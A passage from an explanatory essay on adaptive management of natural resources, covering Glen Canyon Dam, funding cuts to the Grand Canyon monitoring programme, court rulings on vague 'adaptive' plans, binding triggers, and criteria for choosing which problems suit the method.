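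Officials may have accepted the evidence about bass and still refused because they valued electricity more, particularly with the reservoir low and the power system under strain. The thresholds allowed a release but did not require one. The agency that controls the water also has its own interest in storing it and generating power, whereas the aims of the agency that sets duck-hunting rules largely match those of the hunters. Refusing also meant losing a chance to learn, because with Lake Powell so low, 2026 would have been a far more demanding test of cool water than 2024.

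The programme's funding has been insecure too. The Arizona radio station KNAU (2018) reported that the White House budget office had ordered that year that money for the programme go to the Treasury. The Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center, which does much of the science, stood to lose its $10 million budget and 60 employees, according to Sevigny (2018). A state wildlife official told Sevigny that the work had run uninterrupted for decades and that scientists were starting to worry about their jobs. The centre survived, but the episode shows that a single budget order can threaten a long-running record.

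In the summer of 2025 the programme's technical group asked for plans to cut the next year's budget by a further 5, 10 or 15 per cent, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *TWG Budget Motion* (2025). By July 2026 the centre expected its 2027 funding to be at least 15 per cent below the planned $10 million, according to another paper on the bureau's website, *FY27 Proposed Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center Science Activities Budget Reductions* (2026). Even the planned sum was modest. Schmidt had given roughly the same figure in 2014, and American prices rose by more than a third in between, although the two sums may not cover exactly the same work.

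Small administrative cuts can also delay research. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Adaptive Management Program Budget Summary FY25-27* (2026), a 10 per cent cut to the overall budget would reduce contract administration funding from $130,000 to $115,000. The bureau warned that it might then be unable to put every contract in place within the year and might have to delay some projects.

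### Can agencies be made to learn?

Johnson and Pine argue that failures like these are predictable, because agencies tend to reward stability and compliance with procedure. If an agency consistently promotes people who avoid conflict, they eventually run it, so replacing one timid manager makes little difference.

They also distinguish three levels of learning. In single-loop learning, managers adjust their actions in response to results. In double-loop learning, they reconsider their goals and assumptions, and in triple-loop learning, they change the institutions that make the decisions. Johnson and Pine think most programmes achieve single-loop learning at best. Glen Canyon arguably got further, since the 1996 flood overturned an assumption about sand, but the authority to refuse a release did not change hands.

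The account is plausible, but Johnson and Pine used no data and did not compare the careers of candid and cautious managers. Their example from the Missouri River is evidence of outside pressure and has little to do with promotion. Congress authorised a committee there to give governments, tribes and other groups a say in restoring the river. The committee improved representation, but some participants also worked outside it to limit what the recovery programme could do.

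Their remedies include stable funding for monitoring and analysis. As the survival example shows, a series of small or interrupted surveys may never be able to change a decision. Stable funding does not ensure that results are used, however. At Glen Canyon, years of fairly steady funding produced a workable rule for floods that officials could still decline to follow.

Johnson and Pine also want agencies to employ a decision analyst, a trusted person with no policy agenda who keeps scientists, stakeholders and officials working towards a decision. This answers Walters's complaint about leadership. Their main evidence is that most successful projects had a "champion" who did this work. But promising projects may attract champions, and a fair test would also count the failed projects that had one. It is also unclear whether the champions were neutral. Johnson and Pine say the role usually falls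 to researchers who want to influence management, which they regard as a risk of "stealth advocacy". If some projects succeeded because their champions wanted to influence management, a neutral analyst might not achieve the same results.

The cheapest proposal is a decision record that staff update each cycle with the objectives, models, actions, results and reasons for any change. It would make surprising results harder to hide and help new staff understand what their predecessors were testing, which matters when an answer takes twenty years. It would probably not have changed the 2026 decision on cool water, because Reclamation had already put its reason in writing.

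Johnson and Pine acknowledge that a new government can override rules that everyone had agreed, and they want programmes to be as robust to this as possible. But the five reforms they recommend, which include training and rewards for managers who change course in response to evidence, all operate inside agencies and would not bind the politicians above them.

A court order would be much harder for an administration to ignore than a scientific threshold. On 2 December 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, sued the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service under the Endangered Species Act. In *Lawsuit Challenges Failure to Protect Grand Canyon's Imperiled Fish* (2026), the group demands "reliable, enforceable measures" for the canyon's fish. But a court order could also make it harder to vary Glen Canyon Dam's releases in order to learn from them.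 Lawsuits under the same law had that effect on the salmon experiments on the Columbia.

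## When is "adaptive" only a label, and which problems suit the method?

The managers of Glen Canyon Dam ran real experiments and changed a rule because of one. Many other programmes are called "adaptive" but have no hypotheses to test. *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* (Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai, 2006) explains how this happens and argues that agencies often use the method on problems that don't suit it.

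### How a programme decays

Passive adaptive management often turns into trial and error. Suppose again that a dam operator releases extra water to help young salmon. In a sound passive programme, the operator predicts that survival will rise from 8 to 12 per cent, counts the fish every year and revises the estimate. If the operator predicts only that the water will help salmon, almost any count will fit the prediction. Then crews miss some years, and nobody combines the new counts with the old ones. Staff make small changes to the monitoring plan but not to the flow. They may still learn something, but slowly, and they can easily credit the water with an improvement caused by a good year at sea. In the worst cases, according to Gregory and colleagues, nobody updates the data or changes the policy.

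They still recommend passive adaptive management where managers are confident about how the ecosystem works and only need to refine their numerical estimates, or where regulations allow little variation in flow.

According to Gregory and colleagues, the label "adaptive" attracts two groups for different reasons. Senior officials want a respectable way to postpone a hard decision, often until someone else is responsible for it. Biologists want to apply the scientific method to a whole ecosystem, and they tend to design costly experiments that ignore other people's aims, such as jobs or cheap power. Both groups can therefore support the same plan as long as it leaves the dates and budget vague. Gregory and colleagues cite no survey or other evidence, so it is unclear how common either motive is.

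### Promises that bind nobody

Court cases provide evidence from people with no stake in the method's reputation. Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, analysed US federal court opinions published up to 1 January 2015 to identify the agency practices that judges found most deficient. The plans judges faulted lacked clear objectives and processes, set no thresholds for monitoring results, and did not say what the agency would do if a threshold was crossed. Fischman and Ruhl call this "AM-lite", a kind of passive adaptive management that leaves out the steps needed for learning. Courts overturned some of these plans, but US law gives agencies wide discretion, which limits what judges can do.

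The study cannot show how common AM-lite is, because a plan reaches court only if somebody sues, and opponents presumably challenge the weaker ones. Judges also assess whether an agency obeyed the law, not whether its managers learned anything.

The same two law professors had coined the term six years earlier. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, showed that the agencies' own rules were just as vague. A 2008 federal rule requires developers who must make up for damage to wetlands to submit an adaptive management plan, but it leaves the actual measures for a local Army Corps of Engineers official to work out with the developer when a problem arises. The Forest Service praised adaptive management more than twenty times in the preamble to a planning rule from the same year, but the rule itself mentioned it twice and never explained how to do it.

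A vague plan can still help a project win approval. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species. If the evidence is unclear, the agency can make a project easier to approve by promising to monitor the species and adjust the project if harm appears. Work can begin once the approval is final, but the agency decides later whether to adjust anything. If the plan never said how large a decline counts as harm, opponents will struggle to show that the agency broke its promise. Doremus warns in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that agencies can use adaptive management as cover for putting off controversial limits on economic activity.

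Judges sometimes reject such promises. Ruhl and Fischman found that even a carefully designed adaptive procedure cannot replace evidence that a plan will meet the legal standard. A Montana court applied similar reasoning on 11 December 2025 to "condition-based management", a related practice in which an agency approves a project and settles some details later. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses*, the court accepted that the practice can be lawful but vacated the approval of a Forest Service project near Yellowstone National Park. The Forest Service had expected the project to need 56.8 miles of temporary roads, which can disturb grizzly bears, but had not said where they would go. Mountain Journal's *Forest Service Rush to Avoid Red Tape Derails Logging Project* contrasts this with a Washington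 state project that an appeals court had recently allowed because the Forest Service had supplied detailed maps.

A 2026 ruling in California may go further. Laird reported in *Judge invalidates Trump's Endangered Species Act changes* that a federal judge had vacated four provisions of the rules that agencies use to apply the Endangered Species Act. Environmental groups said that agencies must now "firmly commit to any measures relied upon to reduce harm", according to SEJ's *Federal Court Reverses Trump Administration's Past Cuts To ESA*. If they are right, a vague promise to adapt should no longer help a project win approval. The change may not last, because the government had proposed substantially similar versions of most of the vacated provisions in November 2025, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

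In February 2026 the Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80 per cent of its regulations on assessing environmental effects and moved its policies into a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. A handbook is usually easier to change than a regulation and harder to enforce. The change probably does little harm to adaptive management, because the old regulations encouraged the method but did not specify what a plan had to contain.

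### What a trigger would add

A trigger is a monitoring result, set in advance, that requires managers to take a stated action. It replaces "we will adjust if necessary" with something like "if fewer than 10 per cent of the young salmon survive, the operator must change the flow by next spring". If the agency writes this into a permit, opponents can check the figure and ask a court to enforce the rule. The thresholds for cool water at Glen Canyon were weaker because they allowed officials to act but did not require it.

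A trigger also needs a precise survey. Suppose that 12 per cent of the fish survive if the extra water works and 8 per cent if it doesn't, and that any result below 10 per cent obliges the operator to try something else. If the survey has a standard error of 2 percentage points and its errors are normally distributed, a single year's result will lead to the wrong action 16 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 8 points, this rises to 40 per cent. Averaging four independent years reduces these error rates to 2 and 31 per cent. An agency that adopts a binding trigger but cuts its monitoring budget may be obliged to respond to survey error.

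Triggers are also a problem when managers learn something the plan did not anticipate, because they may need to change the trigger. Ruhl and Fischman point out that courts are better equipped to review one final decision than a long series of adjustments. In *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (2014), Craig and Ruhl argue that administrative law should change to accommodate the method. Any such reform would have to let managers revise a trigger for good reasons but not drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

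### Matching the method to the problem

Gregory and colleagues propose fifteen questions for managers to answer before they choose adaptive management. The questions fall into four groups:

- **Scale.** Will results arrive in time for the decision? Can managers test part of the area and apply the results to the rest? Have they allowed for other changes under way?
- **Uncertainty.** Does the plan concentrate on the unknowns that affect the decision? Could surprises or rare events ruin the test?
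- **Costs and benefits.** Will the effect be large enough to matter to managers? Does the plan cover everyone's aims, and does it say when to stop if things go badly?
- **Institutional support.** Does the agency have the leadership, skills and freedom to act on the results? Does the plan involve a taboo trade-off, meaning an exchange that some people refuse to consider at any price?

They try these questions on four hypothetical problems based on real ones.

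| Problem | Time needed | Main difficulty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilising tree seedlings | 2–3 years | Finding staff time | Active |
| Restoring salmon below a dam | 12–16 years, or twice that with replication | Risk to endangered fish | Passive for the dam's flows, with active trials on smaller questions |
| Reducing wildfire fuels near a town | Possibly decades | A fire may not come | Passive at most |
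| Planning land use under climate change | Several decades or more | No comparable region | Not active, and even passive is doubtful |

The fertiliser problem is easy because foresters can assign treatments to plots at random, repeat them and measure the seedlings within a few years. The trial threatens no species and has no organised opponents.

For the salmon, managers might test three or four flow levels and hold each for up to four years, which takes 12 to 16 years. Each flow gets only one period, so if the ocean is poor for salmon during the second, that flow will look bad. Repeating every flow would help to separate the effect of the flow from that of the ocean, but it would take 24 to 32 years. Managers might also have to postpone other work on the river to keep the results clear.

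Gregory and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how strong the first results must be for the experiment to stop early. If the results from two flows met that standard, the experiment could end after eight years. But each flow would have been tested in only one period, so a difference in ocean conditions could still explain the results. Stopping early is safer if managers can compare the results with those from a similar river, or if they have a measurement that the ocean does not affect, such as the survival of young fish before they reach the sea.

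The salmon experiment also involves a taboo trade-off. Both species are endangered, and the experiment would deliberately give them flows that managers expect to be worse. Reducing the added risk will not satisfy someone who rejects any added risk to an endangered fish. Gregory and colleagues observe that planners who face this objection often weaken the treatments, which may then be too small to produce a measurable response. For the dam, Gregory and colleagues would instead choose a single best-guess flow, with written hypotheses, intensive monitoring and triggers. Active experiments might still be possible on smaller streams nearby, to test how logging or house building affects the water.

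In the wildfire problem, managers can thin trees or burn undergrowth on a planned schedule, but they need a wildfire to learn whether either treatment protects the town. If a treated area has a 1 per cent chance of burning each year, it has only an 18 per cent chance of being tested within twenty years. Treating more areas would improve the odds of a test, although no two fires are alike. For a proper comparison, managers would also have to knowingly leave some communities at higher risk.

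The land-use plan has to decide where parks, farms and forests should go as the climate changes. No second region can serve as a control, and the effects may take decades to appear. Gregory and colleagues think adaptive management of this kind of problem is likely to be an expensive failure, and cite the lack of explicit hypotheses and triggers on the Columbia and in the Everglades. By 1990, however, scientists had published rival explanations for the decline in wading birds in the Everglades, so the bigger problem there was probably that nobody had organised management to test them.

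Courts seem to favour adaptive plans at large scales, even though learning is hardest there. Ruhl and Fischman found that plans covering a large area or programme were more likely to survive a legal challenge than small plans. An agency that wants to avoid losing in court therefore has a reason to use the method at large scales.

### Is there anything worth learning?

Gregory and colleagues mostly ask whether managers can carry out a test and whether people will accept it. Doremus first asks whether better information would improve the outcome enough to justify the extra cost. For that to be possible, there must be an information gap that affects the decision, a realistic chance of filling it in time, and the freedom to change course afterwards. Even when all three conditions are met, managers should still roughly compare the costs and benefits.

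Comparing policies under each hypothesis will often show that one policy does well whichever hypothesis is right, so there is little to gain from finding out. In other cases the answer would be valuable but arrives too slowly. Scientists think it will take at least nine years to see how changes in farming affect water quality in Chesapeake Bay, and for the Gulf of Mexico it could take decades. A nine-year delay doesn't necessarily rule out adaptive management if managers will still be deciding what farmers should do when the results arrive.

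Johnson and Pine offer a stricter test with seven questions:

- Does the decision maker have legal authority over the problem?
- Will the decision come up again?
- Can the people involved compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives?
- Is there a finite list of possible actions?
- Can scientists model the system's response and quantify the important uncertainties?
- Can monitoring compare the results with the predictions?
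- Can managers change later decisions in response?

A single "no" means that managers should consider another method. Similar decisions in different places can count as repeats, so the second question rules out fewer problems than it seems to. Doremus gives the example of permits to fill wetlands. Officials can't undo a permit after the wetland is gone, but they can use what happened there to decide on the next one.

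Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer these questions in writing before they call a programme adaptive. Staff trained in decision science would review the answers, and a senior manager would sign them off. Johnson and Pine predict that this would eliminate most cases where "adaptive" is only a label, but they offer no evidence from an agency that has tried it.

A list of conditions is evidently not enough to stop people from using "adaptive management" loosely, although requiring a named manager's signature might make the list harder to ignore. In 2007 the Department of the Interior adopted a policy with six similar conditions, including clear objectives, competing models that managers could test, and monitoring likely to reduce the uncertainty. Almost two decades later, Johnson and Pine, who adapted their own questions from the department's 2009 technical guide, still find people using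 the term for nearly any management process.

Whether a problem suits adaptive management can also change after a programme starts. When planners adopted the method for the Columbia's salmon in 1984, they could reasonably have expected to be free to act on the results. Efforts that began in 1990 to protect the salmon under the Endangered Species Act greatly reduced that freedom. Doremus recommends that outside experts review the case for large programmes and that agencies re-examine it periodically, which would at least reveal such a change.

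### Sound but misapplied?

Gregory and colleagues conclude that the trouble may lie less in the method than in "the indiscriminate choice of contexts" for it. This is plausible for wildfire, where even competent managers can't control when a fire occurs. But it could also excuse every failure, because any problem on which a programme failed could be called unsuitable afterwards.

The criteria make this worse by mixing features of the problem with features of the agency. An agency that lacks leadership or statistical skill would struggle with almost any problem. Gregory and colleagues say that agencies seldom have the necessary skills in-house. If so, the fault lies partly with the agencies and partly with a method that requires more than most of them can provide.

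The best argument for the criteria is that managers can apply them before a programme starts. Assessors could therefore test them by scoring a group of plans without knowing the outcomes, then checking whether managers learned more from the high-scoring programmes. Gregory and colleagues instead applied the criteria to four cases they had written themselves, which shows how the criteria work but not whether they predict success.

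Proponents of strict screening concede that adaptive management may be hardest to use where managers need it most. An endangered species is often the reason for considering the method, and also the reason people will not accept an experiment. Strict screening would limit the method to problems like fertilising seedlings, which foresters could study with an ordinary field trial.

Passive and small-scale adaptive management can still be used on the harder problems, but both have serious weaknesses. Passive adaptive management easily turns into trial and error, and it may never separate the effect of a dam's flow from that of the ocean. A small trial can miss effects that appear only across a whole river, as Walters and Hilborn feared on the Fraser. Doremus adds that critics may dismiss pilot projects as delaying tactics.

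Ruhl and Fischman are more hopeful. They think even AM-lite can be useful if agencies commit to measurable standards and stop using it to avoid legal procedures. For the salmon, that might mean a written prediction, an adequate survey and a binding trigger. Managers might never learn why the fish recovered, but they would have to try something else if the fish did not recover.

An active experiment can sometimes be justified even on an endangered species. If the species is likely to die out under the present policy, trying several alternatives may be the safer choice. Doremus compares this with a medical trial, in which doctors set limits on acceptable harm in advance and stop if the results cross them. The Endangered Species Act allows permits for scientific work that does not jeopardise a species, and clear limits would make it easier to show that an experiment meets this condition. Such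 limits might reassure a judge or a cautious official, but they are unlikely to persuade anyone who considers even a small risk to the species unacceptable.
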